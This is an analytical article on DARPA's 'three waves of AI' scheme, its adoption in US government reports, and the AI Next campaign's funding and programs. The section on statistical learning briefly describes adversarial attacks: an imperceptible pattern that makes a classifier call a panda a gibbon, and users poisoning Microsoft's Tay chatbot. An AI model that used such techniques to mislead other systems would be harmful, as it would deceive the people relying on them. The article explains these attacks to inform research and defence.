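# DARPA's three waves of AI: John Launchbury's scheme and its influence on policy

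## What Launchbury's three waves say, 2015–2017

John Launchbury's three waves of AI sort artificial intelligence by where systems get their knowledge. Launchbury, a computer scientist, devised the scheme while working at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military. In the first wave, handcrafted knowledge, human experts write rules and a computer reasons from them. In the second, statistical learning, a computer fits a model to many examples and uses it to classify or predict. The third wave, contextual adaptation, was still largely a proposal when Launchbury described it. Its systems would build explanatory models of how things come about and use them to learn and reason in unfamiliar situations.

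The first two waves describe AI's past and present, while the third is a forecast. DARPA pays for research, so the forecast was also a case for funding. In Defense One's *Pentagon research chief* (2016), Arati Prabhakar, then DARPA's director, said the agency saw the limits of existing AI as "the next opportunity to drive the technology forward" and was investing in the hope of creating the third wave.

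### Origin and dates

Launchbury came to DARPA from Galois, the company he founded in 1999 to use mathematical methods to make computer systems more trustworthy. He joined the agency as a program manager in July 2014. In September 2015 he became director of its Information Innovation Office (I2O), which funds work on cybersecurity, data analysis and AI.

In *John Launchbury*, a talk abstract on Galois' website, Launchbury wrote that he began speaking of three waves in 2015, both to understand a burst of progress in machine learning and "to put DARPA I2O's research portfolio into context". This is a recollection, written eight years later when he returned to the scheme to discuss language models. The scheme was in public use by May 2, 2016, when Prabhakar spoke at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, of applying the first and second waves and investing in a third.

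Sources give several dates for the talk because DARPA presented the same material more than once. A footnote in *Artificial Intelligence*, a March 2018 assessment by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs and advises Congress, dates Launchbury's "A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence" to October 3, 2016. Prabhakar used nearly the same slides in *Powerful But Limited*. Her deck is undated, but *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the National Academies' agenda for a one-day meeting in Washington, lists it as her keynote for December 12, 2016.

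The video that made the scheme widely known followed in February 2017. The Lifeboat Foundation had reposted it as *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017) by February 22, and 33rd Square's *DARPA's Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017) still described it as new on February 28. The words are probably older than the recording, because the full text, published under Launchbury's name as Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*, calls DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge a success of "this year", and the final of that contest was in August 2016.

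### The four abilities

Launchbury defined AI broadly, as "a programmed ability to process information". He split that ability into four parts to compare the waves. On Prabhakar's slides, the four are perceiving rich, complex and subtle information, learning within an environment, abstracting to create new meanings, and reasoning to plan and decide. The table gives the ratings in words, based on Launchbury's talk and, for the first two waves, GAO's summary of it.

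| Ability | Handcrafted knowledge | Statistical learning | Contextual adaptation (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Weak | Strong | Strong: perceives the world through its own model |
| Learning | None | Strong, given suitable data | Strong: learns how to structure the model |
| Abstracting | None | None | Some: "may even start" to abstract |
| Reasoning | Strong, within a narrow domain | Minimal | Strong: reasons and decides with the model |

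These ratings are Launchbury's judgments, and he tied none of them to a test or unit. Abstracting is the hardest of the four to define. The slides mention new meanings, but in the talk Launchbury first described it as applying knowledge from one level at another, and later as carrying knowledge from one domain to another. A system might do one of these and fail at the others, so people could disagree about whether a given machine can abstract.

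### Handcrafted knowledge

Launchbury's main example of the first wave is TurboTax, a program that prepares US tax returns. Tax lawyers and accountants turn the tax code into rules, and the program applies them to the facts of one person's case, such as the figures on a wage statement. Scheduling software, logistics programs and chess programs are also first-wave systems. These systems can reason through a long chain of consequences without error, but they cannot learn new rules and they handle uncertainty badly.

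Launchbury took the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which systems built on first-wave techniques examined computer code and found its vulnerabilities, as proof that the first-wave approach was "still very relevant". The waves are therefore numbered in the order their techniques rose to prominence, and an earlier wave can keep advancing alongside a later one.

A machine runs into trouble when it has to deal with the natural world. In 2004 DARPA held a race for driverless cars over roughly 150 miles of desert tracks in California and Nevada. No car got further than eight miles. According to Prabhakar's slides, the vehicles followed their satellite-navigation waypoints very accurately but missed obstacles ahead or detected ones that did not exist. Launchbury said the vision systems could not tell whether a dark shape in the distance was a shadow or a rock, and therefore whether to swerve or drive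 on.

A year later five cars completed the course. Launchbury credited machine learning, particularly its use of probabilities. A probabilistic algorithm interpreted the sensor readings, learned what the terrain looked like and mapped the best surface to drive on, instead of applying a fixed rule for what counts as a rock. The teams also had an extra year to improve everything else about their vehicles, so the two races illustrate the change of method but don't show how much of the improvement came from it.

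### Statistical learning

By the time of the talk, second-wave systems recognized voices and faces and sorted people's photographs. Prabhakar's slides also list Apple's assistant Siri and AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. Launchbury explained that engineers put a great deal of work into designing a statistical model for each kind of problem, and then train it on data specific to that problem. He wanted to correct the impression that such computers simply learn by themselves.

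Launchbury used geometry to explain what the training achieves. A computer stores a gray picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each dot. A picture 28 dots wide and 28 high is therefore a list of 784 numbers, or a single point in a space of 784 dimensions. Most points in that space are meaningless speckle. Under the manifold hypothesis, data from the natural world cluster on much smaller structures within the space, called manifolds. Pictures of a handwritten "one" lie on one manifold and pictures of a "two" on another. Recognizing a digit then means finding which manifold a new point belongs to.

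Separating the clumps is difficult because they wind around one another, and nobody can write down a simple rule for the border between them. Launchbury illustrated the problem in two dimensions, with a red curve and a blue curve coiled together in a spiral. No straight line can separate the two curves. But if the sheet they lie on were elastic, one could stretch some parts and squash others until a straight line could separate them.

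A neural network does this stretching and squashing in layers. Launchbury called such networks "spreadsheets on steroids". Numbers enter at the first layer, each layer calculates new numbers from the previous ones, and after perhaps twenty layers the classes are separated. In standard notation, a layer turns a list of numbers x into σ(Wx + b). The table of weights W stretches and turns the space, b shifts it, and σ, a fixed curve applied to each number separately, squashes it. Without σ, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single stretch, turn and shift, which could not separate the spiral arms.

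Training sets the network's weights, which start at random values, so the first answers are wrong. The training program gives the network an example with a known answer, compares the output with that answer, and works backward through the layers to find how a small change in each weight would alter the error. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Each weight w becomes w − η(∂L/∂w), where L is the size of the error and η is a small step size. The program repeats this with the next example. Launchbury spoke of 50,000 or 100,000 repetitions, each making the network slightly better at telling a one from a two, or his own face from his son's.

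He called the technique "astonishingly powerful" given its simple foundations. DARPA was using it to detect cyberattacks in network traffic as they happened and to share crowded radio frequencies. He also listed a ship that could navigate for months without human direction as a second-wave system. But he had reservations, because a network can classify a picture correctly without understanding the context in which anyone would want the classification.

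His first piece of evidence was a captioning error. A system by the researchers Andrej Karpathy and Li Fei-Fei captioned a photograph of a baby with a toothbrush "A young boy is holding a baseball bat". On Prabhakar's slide, the same system's caption for a photograph of a construction worker in an orange vest is sensible. From such contrasts Launchbury concluded that second-wave systems are "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable". Their average over thousands of pictures may be excellent, but it does not show which answers will be absurd. Prabhakar made a related point at the Atlantic Council, saying that these systems beat people at identifying images overall but "are wrong in ways that no human would ever be wrong".

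The panda example was a deliberate attack. An image-recognition system correctly labeled a photograph of a panda. An engineer then studied the system's calculations, designed a faint pattern to exploit them, and added it to the photograph. People see no difference between the two pictures, but the system labeled the second one a gibbon with 99 percent certainty. The attacker changes each dot of the picture by a tiny amount until the point representing the picture crosses a border, and leaves alone the weights that training would adjust.

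Launchbury's last example was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter and withdrew within 24 hours. Tay kept learning from its conversations, so when users deliberately sent it offensive messages, it began to produce its own. Tay was designed to reflect what it received, so the fault lay in the data. Launchbury concluded that anyone running a system that keeps learning must be careful about what data reach it.

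Only the caption bears directly on his verdict, because it shows an ordinary input producing a bizarre result. The panda shows that an adversary can cause errors, and Tay shows that an adversary can corrupt the learning itself. All are anecdotes, and Launchbury gave no error rates. For a military agency, however, a rare failure may matter more than a good average. Defense One reports that Prabhakar would trust AI to immediately counter an unfamiliar radar signal, but warned that a self-driving car relying on sophisticated image understanding might be "imperfect in some dangerous ways". She was illustrating the second wave's limits with driverless cars, which had been DARPA's showcase for it.

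### Contextual adaptation

Launchbury introduced the third wave with a picture of a cat. A second-wave system could explain the label "cat" only by reporting that it had the highest calculated probability. He wanted a system that could also point to the ears, paws and fur. DARPA was already pursuing this aim in a program on explainable AI.

His fuller example was handwriting. A second-wave system needs 50,000 or 100,000 examples to become good at recognizing digits. Launchbury remarked that a parent would get bored showing a child how to write something that many times, and that a child may need only one or two examples. He proposed giving the machine a model of how the hand moves across the page to form each digit. To classify a new image, the system compares it with what the movements for, say, a four and a nine would produce, and picks the better match. The scheme counts such a model as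 explanatory because it represents the process that made the mark, whereas a statistical classifier represents only which patterns of dots go with which label.

Launchbury's example closely matches work published in *Science* in December 2015. *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) described a system that recognizes an unfamiliar written character after seeing it once. Launchbury named no study, and no record establishes that he had a particular one in mind.

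They collected 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems, recording both the finished images and the pen strokes that produced them. Their model treats each character as a small program for drawing it. A program has parts, which are strokes from the moment the pen touches the page until it lifts; subparts, which are simpler movements separated by brief pauses; and relations, which fix where one stroke begins relative to another. For a single drawing, the model's probabilities multiply as

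P(ψ, θ, I) = P(ψ) × P(θ | ψ) × P(I | θ).

Here ψ is the character as a type, θ is one particular act of drawing it, including the irregularities of handwriting, and I is the resulting image. Read from left to right, the formula describes how a character gets onto paper. To recognize a character, the model works in reverse, searching for the drawing programs most likely to have produced the image.

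The main test gave people and machines one image of a new character and asked them to find the same character among 20 from the same alphabet. Guessing would be wrong 95 percent of the time. The 40 human participants erred on 4.5 percent of trials, the drawing model on 3.3 percent, a standard image-recognition network on 13.5 percent, and a network designed for comparing pairs of images on 8.0 percent. When the researchers removed the drawing model's ability to build characters out of several parts, its error rate rose to 14.0 percent, which suggests that much of its accuracy came from its structure. The model also drew new versions of characters, and judges who compared these with versions drawn by people identified the machine's only 52 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent.

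Launchbury's phrase "one or two examples" needs qualifying. The model learned each new character from one example, but it had already studied 964 other characters from 30 alphabets, including how people drew them. It could manage with less experience. When it had studied only five alphabets, its error rate was still about 4 percent, while the standard network's rose to between 22 and 24 percent. The model also did not demonstrably beat people. *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019), a progress report, notes that the human error rate is an upper bound, since the participants answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate.

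The other qualification, more serious for the theory, is that by 2019 a neural network with no model of the pen had brought the error rate on this task down to 1.5 percent. Its designers had added training material by rotating characters to create new ones and by distorting the images. Another well-regarded type of network had an error rate of about 30 percent when Lake and colleagues retrained it on only five alphabets. The explanatory model therefore kept a large advantage when training data was scarce, and nobody had yet tried a network on the full set of tasks, which includes drawing and inventing characters as well as recognizing them. But on recognition alone, a second-wave method with enough data had matched the result that was supposed to require a third-wave method.

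DARPA's definition of the third wave has two parts, which appear on separate lines of Prabhakar's slides. The first concerns how the systems are built, with engineers creating ones that "construct explanatory models for classes of real-world phenomena". The second is the systems' ability to learn and reason "as they encounter new tasks and situations". The drawing model satisfies the first part and, for written characters, much of the second. The 1.5 percent network shows some of the ability but doesn't construct explanatory models. Neither Launchbury nor Prabhakar said how to classify a system that meets only one part.

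The entry for each wave describes how its systems are built and then what they can do. The first two entries end with weaknesses: no learning and poor handling of uncertainty for the first wave, and no contextual capability and minimal reasoning for the second. The third ends instead with another benefit, natural communication between machines and people. Launchbury himself was more guarded, and said that "a whole lot of work" remained before anyone could build such systems.

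DARPA kept the two-part wording, which David Gunning, who ran its explainable AI program, repeated in slides from about the end of 2017. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research at DARPA*, he renamed the first wave "symbolic reasoning" and summed up the three waves with the verbs describe, predict and explain. He also drew the four abilities around a central explanatory model. The system perceives by extracting information from natural sources, reasons by exploring the model to predict and plan, and abstracts by developing general principles from what it has learned. In that picture the abilities depend on the model, so the two parts of the definition are hard to separate.

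Not everyone who adopted the scheme tied them together. In September 2016 a co-founder of the start-up Cogitai, who had heard Launchbury present the scheme, published a variant in a blog post. The author was probably Satinder Singh, a University of Michigan professor and the company's chief scientist, but could also have been Mark Ring, its chief executive and another co-founder. Both men worked on related subjects. Ring's *Not Actual Size* describes Cogitai as a start-up focused on continual learning, and Singh's *On Intrinsic Rewards and Continual Learning* sets out the research that continual learning would require.

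The Cogitai post called the third wave "continual learning" and added that AI researchers had not quite settled on a name. Prabhakar's slides list "continuous learning" as one of several third-wave technologies, beside explainable AI and automatically built causal models, but the post made it the defining feature. Third-wave systems would adapt from moment to moment, learn new skills quickly, sometimes from one example, and set some of their own goals, whereas second-wave systems need a well-defined task. The post predicted that they would need more elaborate designs than second-wave systems, but did not require them to build explanatory models.

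## How government reports and researchers took up the three waves

The scheme appeared in a White House document in October 2016, four months before the video. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) set priorities for federally funded research, especially in areas where industry was unlikely to invest. Launchbury represented DARPA on the interagency task force that developed the plan.

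In its account of the state of AI, the council wrote that research "has advanced in three technology waves". The first "focused on handcrafted knowledge", chiefly the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s. The second, from the 2000s onward, was the rise of machine learning. The council also described a "possible third wave", in which engineers could create systems that "construct explanatory models for classes of real world phenomena" and "learn and reason as they encounter new tasks and situations". These phrases match the two parts of DARPA's definition almost word for word, but the passage credits neither DARPA nor Launchbury. Launchbury was on the task force, so he or his office probably supplied the wording, though the plan does not identify who drafted which part.

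The case for a third wave also resembles Launchbury's. The council observed that image-recognition systems needed people to label thousands of examples, while most humans can learn from a few, and that children easily make sense of cluttered scenes that confuse machines.

But the council also widened the idea by describing a third wave that "focuses on explanatory and general AI technologies". General AI works well across many kinds of task, whereas narrow AI does one specialized job. Under DARPA's definition, a third-wave system only has to cope with new situations within some class of phenomena, so it could still be narrow AI, as Launchbury's own handwriting example would be.

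### The third wave becomes general AI

Later reports to Congress kept this wider meaning. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a two-page briefing by the analyst Laurie Harris, credited DARPA with identifying the waves and described the third as "moving towards general AI". Harris also reported that most analysts thought general AI was unlikely for decades. A member of Congress might conclude from these two statements that the third wave was also decades away, although DARPA was already funding research under that heading.

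GAO gave the fullest official account of the scheme in its March 2018 technology assessment, which came out of a July 2017 forum of 21 experts. GAO told the House science committee that AI had no universally accepted definition and offered the waves as another way to understand the field. It credited Launchbury, used his four abilities to compare the waves, and attributed to him the view that "we are just at the beginning of the third wave". GAO's chief scientist, Timothy Persons, repeated the account before two House subcommittees on June 26, 2018.

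In its summary, GAO wrote that third-wave systems "combine the strengths of first- and second-wave AI" and can also handle context, abstract and explain. This combination is missing from DARPA's two-part definition. DARPA had asked for explanatory models but did not specify that engineers should get them by joining rules to statistics. GAO's wording makes the third wave sound like a merger of the first two, a reading that some researchers also favored.

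By August 2019 GAO saw the third wave as much further off. It published a blog post reassuring readers that nothing like Skynet, the fictional computer system in *Terminator 2*, was near, on the anniversary of the day Skynet becomes self-aware in the film. Such a machine would need "broad reasoning abilities, sometimes called third-wave AI", which GAO considered "highly unlikely in the foreseeable future". GAO said the most advanced AI was still in the second wave.

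The statements "just at the beginning" and "highly unlikely in the foreseeable future" were made only seventeen months apart. The post describes no failed experiment or abandoned program to explain the change. The two statements are compatible if the first is about research getting under way and the second is about machines with broad, humanlike reasoning. But they forecast different things under the same name, "third wave". Only a machine with broad reasoning would prove the 2019 forecast wrong, while a much more limited system might meet Launchbury's original definition.

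### The crewless ship

The clearest example of how hard the categories are to apply is a ship that sails for months without a crew. Launchbury had listed it among DARPA's uses of second-wave technology. GAO's 2018 assessment made it the example of the third wave, describing a ship that navigates "without human intervention for a few months at a time" while sensing other vessels, following sea lanes and carrying out its tasks. GAO repeated the example in its testimony to Congress.

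GAO gave no reason for the change, which is harder to explain because the same passage puts self-driving cars in the second wave. A self-driving car also senses other traffic, keeps to lanes and completes a journey without a driver. The ship operates for longer, but the scheme doesn't make endurance a test of the third wave. GAO may have reasoned that the ship combines the strengths of the first two waves because it obeys navigation rules while interpreting its sensors. By that reasoning, though, a car that obeys traffic rules would also belong to the third wave.

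In February 2022 GAO returned to the ship it had used to illustrate third-wave AI, in a report on AI for weapon systems written for the Senate Armed Services Committee. GAO now called contextual adaptation the "third and potential future type" of AI and offered a hypothetical, fully autonomous ship as "a potential example". The ship could maneuver in situations for which it had no specific training, such as bad weather or contested waters, and would plan and carry out military missions much as a person would.

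The three accounts could all be right if they concern different ships. A ship that crosses an ocean on familiar routes might need only second-wave methods, while one that handles an unforeseen blockade might need more. The scheme sorts machines mainly by how they work, but "sails for months without a crew" describes a task. To classify a real ship, one would need to know whether its software contains an explanatory model and how it behaves in conditions unlike those in its training. GAO supplied neither kind of evidence in 2018 and had no actual ship to examine in 2022.

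GAO's 2022 version at least suggests testing how a machine copes with unfamiliar situations, but unfamiliarity comes in degrees. Officials at the Army Research Laboratory told GAO that current AI "must be carefully programmed or trained for every situation" it encounters. Taken literally, that is too strong, because classifiers are trained to give right answers on data they have not seen before. A network trained on ships in calm water may recognize a ship in light rain but fail to recognize one in a storm. Neither GAO nor DARPA specified how far conditions must depart from the training data before success counts as contextual adaptation.

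GAO's 2018 assessment contains another borderline case, a technique called transfer learning. Engineers trained a neural network on general pictures and then adapted it to diagnose diabetic eye disease. Because of the earlier training, they needed fewer medical images to match human specialists. Launchbury had described abstracting partly as carrying knowledge from one domain to another, which is roughly what this network did, but GAO presented it as an advance in machine learning. GAO's 2022 definition of contextual adaptation would exclude the network because it requires a machine to adjust "without needing to be retrained", a condition that DARPA's definition doesn't include.

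Explainable AI is also hard to assign to a wave. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a longer Congressional Research Service report, Harris gave it as an example of third-wave technology. DARPA's description of its explainable AI program, which GAO quoted, refers to "new machine learning systems" that can explain their rationale. A statistical classifier with an added explanation could fit that description without having a model of how the things it classifies come about. Harris's example therefore identifies the third wave by one of its goals, explanation, rather than by its method, which is to build such models.

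Reports even differ on when the second wave began. The White House plan and Harris's 2017 briefing date it from about the 2000s, and her 2021 report dates it from the 1990s. GAO wrote in 2022 that the field "moved into machine learning around the 1950s". One can defend all these dates, depending on whether one counts the invention of a technique, its spread among researchers or its commercial success. But if the second wave began in the 1950s, it preceded the expert systems of the 1980s, which the White House plan put in the first wave.

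Harris also gave different reasoning for Launchbury's phrase "individually unreliable". Instead of his absurd captions, she used the example of a face-recognition system that works well for some people and badly for others because it was trained on too narrow a range of skin tones. Unlike Launchbury's captioning errors, which looked arbitrary, these errors predictably affect one group, and better training data could reduce them without a move to a third wave.

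### Vocabulary and decisions

These documents show that officials found the waves useful for explaining AI. There is much less evidence that the scheme changed a decision. The most plausible case is the 2016 strategic plan, which set research priorities, several of which suit the third wave: explainable systems, learning from small amounts of data, and general-purpose AI. But the National Science and Technology Council also drew on federal agencies, public meetings and comments, and published research. It arranged the plan's seven strategies by subject, assigned none of them to a wave, and did not dictate research agendas to individual agencies.

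The proposals from GAO's 2017 forum did not depend on the scheme either. Participants wanted policymakers to encourage data sharing, improve safety and security, update regulation and decide what level of risk was acceptable. They also called for research on high-quality labeled data, which second-wave systems need, and explainable AI, which Launchbury associated with the third wave. GAO did not use the waves to rank either research topic above the other.

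GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Framework*, published in June 2021, gives auditors and managers questions and procedures for examining AI systems, grouped under governance, data, performance and monitoring. GAO reprinted the three waves as background and limited the framework to current technology, "which relies heavily on machine learning methods". That limit coincides with the second wave, but GAO stated it without mentioning waves. GAO drew the framework's practices from auditing standards, published principles and experts, and none of them depends on Launchbury's scheme.

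The framework and the 2022 weapons report both cite GAO's own 2018 assessment as the source of the waves. In the weapons report, GAO wrote that it had "previously identified three waves or types of AI" and did not mention DARPA in that passage. A reader who first met the scheme there would take it for GAO's own classification. The repetition in GAO's reports is therefore weak evidence that several groups of experts had independently found the categories sound.

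The scheme also fitted awkwardly with the weapons report's general definition of AI as systems that solve problems and "continually get better at their assigned tasks". GAO's example of the first type was aircraft-maintenance software that diagnoses faults using rules written by maintenance professionals. Such software does not improve with use, so the general definition excludes one of the three types. GAO avoided much of the difficulty by stating that "AI" would mean machine learning unless otherwise noted. The main body of the report covers that technology's practical problems, such as obtaining labeled images of submarines.

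Congress based its legal definitions of AI on other frameworks. Harris recounted that the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 contained the first definition of AI in federal statute. It drew on a common division into systems that think like humans, act like humans, think rationally or act rationally, which GAO had described alongside the waves in 2018. A second definition, enacted for the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative, covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" toward objectives set by people. It includes abstracting perceptions into models among the things AI systems do. Launchbury had said in his talk that second-wave systems had no ability to abstract, so the word has a much less demanding sense in the law.

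The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2020) explained the field to Congress in terms of narrow and general AI rather than DARPA's three waves. It still repeated a DARPA warning, quoting Prabhakar's remark about machines making errors that no human would make in a discussion of how military AI might fail.

### Neurosymbolic AI and rival numberings

Some of the attention from researchers came through people close to DARPA. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a special issue of its magazine on DARPA's impact on the field. In their introduction, Scott Fouse, Stephen Cross and Zachary Lapin presented five articles exploring DARPA's three waves. Prabhakar and Steven Walker, both former directors of DARPA, contributed to the introduction. An issue about the agency's achievements would naturally include the agency's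 own account of history, so it is weak evidence of how widely other researchers accepted that account.

In *The Duality of Data and Knowledge Across the Three Waves of AI* (2021), Amit Sheth and Krishnaprasad Thirunarayan credited the waves to DARPA and retold them as a history of knowledge in AI. In their account, knowledge written down by people was central to the first wave, data displaced it in the second, and it was returning in the third. They favored neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or logic. Artur d'Avila Garcez and Luís Lamb made a similar claim in the title of *Neurosymbolic AI: The 3rd Wave* (2020). The title alone does not show that they took the number from Launchbury, since combining neural networks with logic was an established research aim long before his talk.

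Neurosymbolic AI fits GAO's description of the third wave well, because it combines the techniques of the first two. It fits DARPA's description less well, because a system can be neurosymbolic without being third-wave in DARPA's sense, or the other way around. If a neural network read the figures on a wage statement and passed them to TurboTax's rules, the combined system would be neurosymbolic, but it would have no explanatory model and could not work out what to do about a new tax. The character-drawing program by Lake and colleagues, by contrast, has an explanatory model but no neural network.

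Histories of AI often number the waves differently, counting periods of enthusiasm separated by "winters" of reduced progress and activity. On one such count, the first boom followed the field's founding in the 1950s, the second came with the expert systems of the 1980s, and the third is the boom in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. A January 2026 survey of human-centered AI uses "third wave" in this sense. Launchbury counted methods, so he put expert systems in the first wave and deep learning in the second. The claim that the third wave of AI has arrived is therefore uncontroversial if waves are booms, but under Launchbury's scheme it is a disputed claim about machine reasoning.

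## The AI Next campaign, from 2018

DARPA's AI Next campaign is the spending decision that the three waves most likely shaped, if they shaped any. The agency's director, Steven Walker, announced it on September 7, 2018, at the close of DARPA's sixtieth-anniversary symposium in Maryland. In the press release, DARPA (2018) committed more than $2 billion over several years to "new and existing programs" and presented contextual adaptation as the next advance in AI.

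DARPA justified the campaign by citing much the same limits of the first two waves that Launchbury had described. Walker added that because machines could not reason about context, their training had to "cover every eventuality, which is not only costly, but ultimately impossible".

### How much of the money was new

Walker described a "five-year, almost $2 billion plan" that would include all of DARPA's AI investments, so the campaign did not add $2 billion to the agency's AI budget. He also said that 80 of its 250 programs were related to AI, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Director Unveils AI Next Initiative to Focus on Third-Wave Artificial Intelligence*. The press release gives a similar total, with more than 20 programs trying to push AI beyond the second wave and more than 60 applying it in some way. However, the campaign's boundary was loosely defined, and a later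 DARPA summary, *AI Next*, puts the whole portfolio at "some 50" programs.

DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) shows funding for the main applied-research project for AI rising from $69.2 million in fiscal year 2018 to $96.9 million in 2019 and a requested $161.2 million in 2020. Of the 2020 request, $63.7 million was for three new programs and $97.5 million for programs already under way. Planned spending on the project from 2020 through 2024 totals about $869 million, less than half the campaign's headline figure.

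The rest had to come from other parts of the budget. A second *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), for basic research, shows mathematics and computer science growing from $174.7 million in 2018 to a requested $220.8 million in 2020, but that line covers more than AI. Inside Defense reported a total request of $409 million for AI-related research in 2020. If DARPA had held its whole AI budget at that level for five years, it would have spent $2.05 billion, roughly the headline figure.

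Cornillie, in *Finding Artificial Intelligence Money in the Fiscal 2020 Budget*, a Bloomberg Government analysis, reached a different total for DARPA, $506 million, by searching budget entries for five terms, including "machine learning". Cornillie also warned of "AI-washing", the relabeling of existing work to attract money. Of 254 AI-related activities that the Pentagon carried over from its 2019 request, more than 70 had shown no recognizable AI component the year before. That count covers the whole Pentagon, so it does not show that DARPA relabeled anything.

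The growth also began before the campaign. In February 2018, seven months before Walker's speech, DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2018) attributed an increase planned for 2019 to new programs in AI and human-machine collaboration.

These documents give no total for third-wave research because DARPA listed its AI programs by name and purpose, not by wave. The three programs new in 2020 varied in how closely they matched Launchbury's idea of the third wave. KAIROS, the closest, was to learn general patterns of how events unfold and use them to infer missing or future events, which comes close to building an explanatory model. It accounted for $15.5 million, about a quarter of the money for new programs. Another program was to merge databases without an engineer having to match them up by hand. The third was to speed up Pentagon processes such as approving software for use,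 though DARPA expected it to draw on research into causal reasoning.

### Five areas, mostly second-wave

DARPA's *AI Next Campaign*, the program's web page, divides the work into five areas.

| Area | Planned work | Relation to the waves |
|---|---|---|
| New capabilities | Using AI in more than 60 programs, from cyberattack analysis to prosthetic limbs, and automating software approval | Mostly applies existing methods |
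| Robust AI | Finding out how and when AI systems fail | Improves existing methods |
| Adversarial AI | Protecting machine learning from deceptive inputs, corrupted training data and cyberattack | Improves second-wave methods |
| High-performance AI | Faster hardware that uses less power, and less need for labeled data | Improves second-wave methods |
| Next-generation AI | Systems that explain their actions and reason with common sense | Pursues the third wave |

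Four of the five areas mainly apply or improve existing methods. For software approval, for example, DARPA thought that "known AI and other technologies" might be enough. High-performance AI is a partial exception, because DARPA included in it learning from fewer labeled examples, which was one of Launchbury's reasons for wanting a third wave.

Peter Highnam, the deputy director who led the campaign, openly acknowledged this balance in July 2019. According to DSIAC's *Algorithmic Warfare* (2019), a summary from a Pentagon information center, he gave reporters three aims: making second-wave systems more robust, applying them aggressively to new uses, and examining third-wave technologies further. "We haven't completed the second wave of technologies," he said. Eight months earlier, DARPA (2018) had described the entire $2 billion as an investment "to create the third wave of AI technologies"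 when it announced a conference on its AI work.

Highnam also relabeled the waves as describe, recognize and explain. Only "recognize" was new, since Gunning had already used describe, predict and explain. The word suits image classifiers but leaves out prediction, which Launchbury had included. Highnam associated "explain" with context and trust, whereas DARPA's original definition of the third wave required an explanatory model.

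In July 2018 DARPA announced AI Exploration, a scheme to fund quick tests of new ideas, and made it a key part of the campaign. Simplified contracts were meant to get projects started within three months of DARPA announcing an opportunity. Researchers had 18 months from the award to establish whether their idea was feasible. Walker said the projects would be "deep dives into this potential third-wave of AI". Such a project can expose a bad idea at low cost, but 18 months is a short time to build a working system. DARPA gave its larger programs on explanation and common sense four years each.

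### Explainable AI

The Explainable AI program started in May 2017, sixteen months before the AI Next campaign it became part of. Defense One's *DARPA kicks off $2B AI initiative* lists it among the campaign's existing programs, along with a program that applied machine learning to radio signals. DARPA spent $17.4 million on Explainable AI in fiscal year 2018 and requested $26.1 million for 2020.

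In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe the program's aim as AI that can explain its reasons to a human user, describe its own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future. The intended user was someone who had to act on the AI's output, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of an algorithm's recommendations to pursue and which are false alarms.

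Eleven teams built systems, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator. The builders had three strategies:

- **Deep explanation** modifies a neural network so that it learns features people can understand, or generates an explanation along with its answer.
- **Interpretable models** are more structured or causal from the start. Gunning and Aha's examples include Bayesian program learning, the method behind Lake and colleagues' character-drawing system.
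- **Model induction** leaves the original system as it is, experiments with its inputs and outputs, and infers a simpler model that behaves approximately the same way.

Of these, only interpretable models clearly fit DARPA's definition of the third wave. A team led by the company Charles River Analytics built causal models, but of the AI system rather than the things it classified. The team systematically included or removed a concept, observed how the system's output changed, and turned the result into a narrative for the user.

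Researchers planned to test whether explanations helped by having people do a task under four conditions: with full explanations, with partial ones, with none, and with a standard system that could not produce explanations. They would measure users' satisfaction and performance, how well users understood the system, and whether they trusted it appropriately.

By July 2021 the program's studies had involved 12,700 people. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of DARPA slides, Turek reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Preference alone is weak evidence that explanations help, since people may like ones that don't. Turek also reported that explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough, that they were more useful when the AI was wrong, and that the mental effort of interpreting them could make people do worse. He gave no sizes for these effects.

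Some of the techniques also made the AI more accurate. Guided Zoom corrects a classifier's mistakes by comparing the evidence behind its decision with the evidence it acquired in training. It raised accuracy from 82.3 to 85.0 percent on a set of bird pictures, from 86.9 to 88.3 percent on dogs, and from 87.5 to 88.9 percent on aircraft. In a medical study, a system illustrated its diagnoses of collapsed lungs with examples of what it had learned. Radiologists predicted the algorithm's answers better than they predicted the condition. They may therefore have learned about the machine from the examples, which was the program's purpose, without getting better at diagnosis.

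The program delivered part of what Launchbury had asked for in his cat example, a machine that could give its reasons. But the systems in Turek's slides are mostly image classifiers and self-driving software with explanations or human advice added, and the slides do not show a general move to explanatory models.

### Machine Common Sense

Gunning also ran the competition for Machine Common Sense, a program that began under AI Next. In Defense One's *DARPA wants AI with common sense* (2018), he called the lack of common sense "one of the biggest barriers" between narrow AI and more general AI. The call for proposals, DARPA's *Machine Common Sense (MCS)* (2018), uses the sentence "I saw the Grand Canyon flying to New York" to illustrate the problem, since people know without thinking that the canyon was not flying.

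DARPA planned four years of work on two strategies, starting in June 2019. In one, machines would learn from experience as a child does, until they matched an 18-month-old's understanding of objects, places and agents (beings that act on goals). In the other, they would read the Web and answer questions using the general knowledge of an average American adult.

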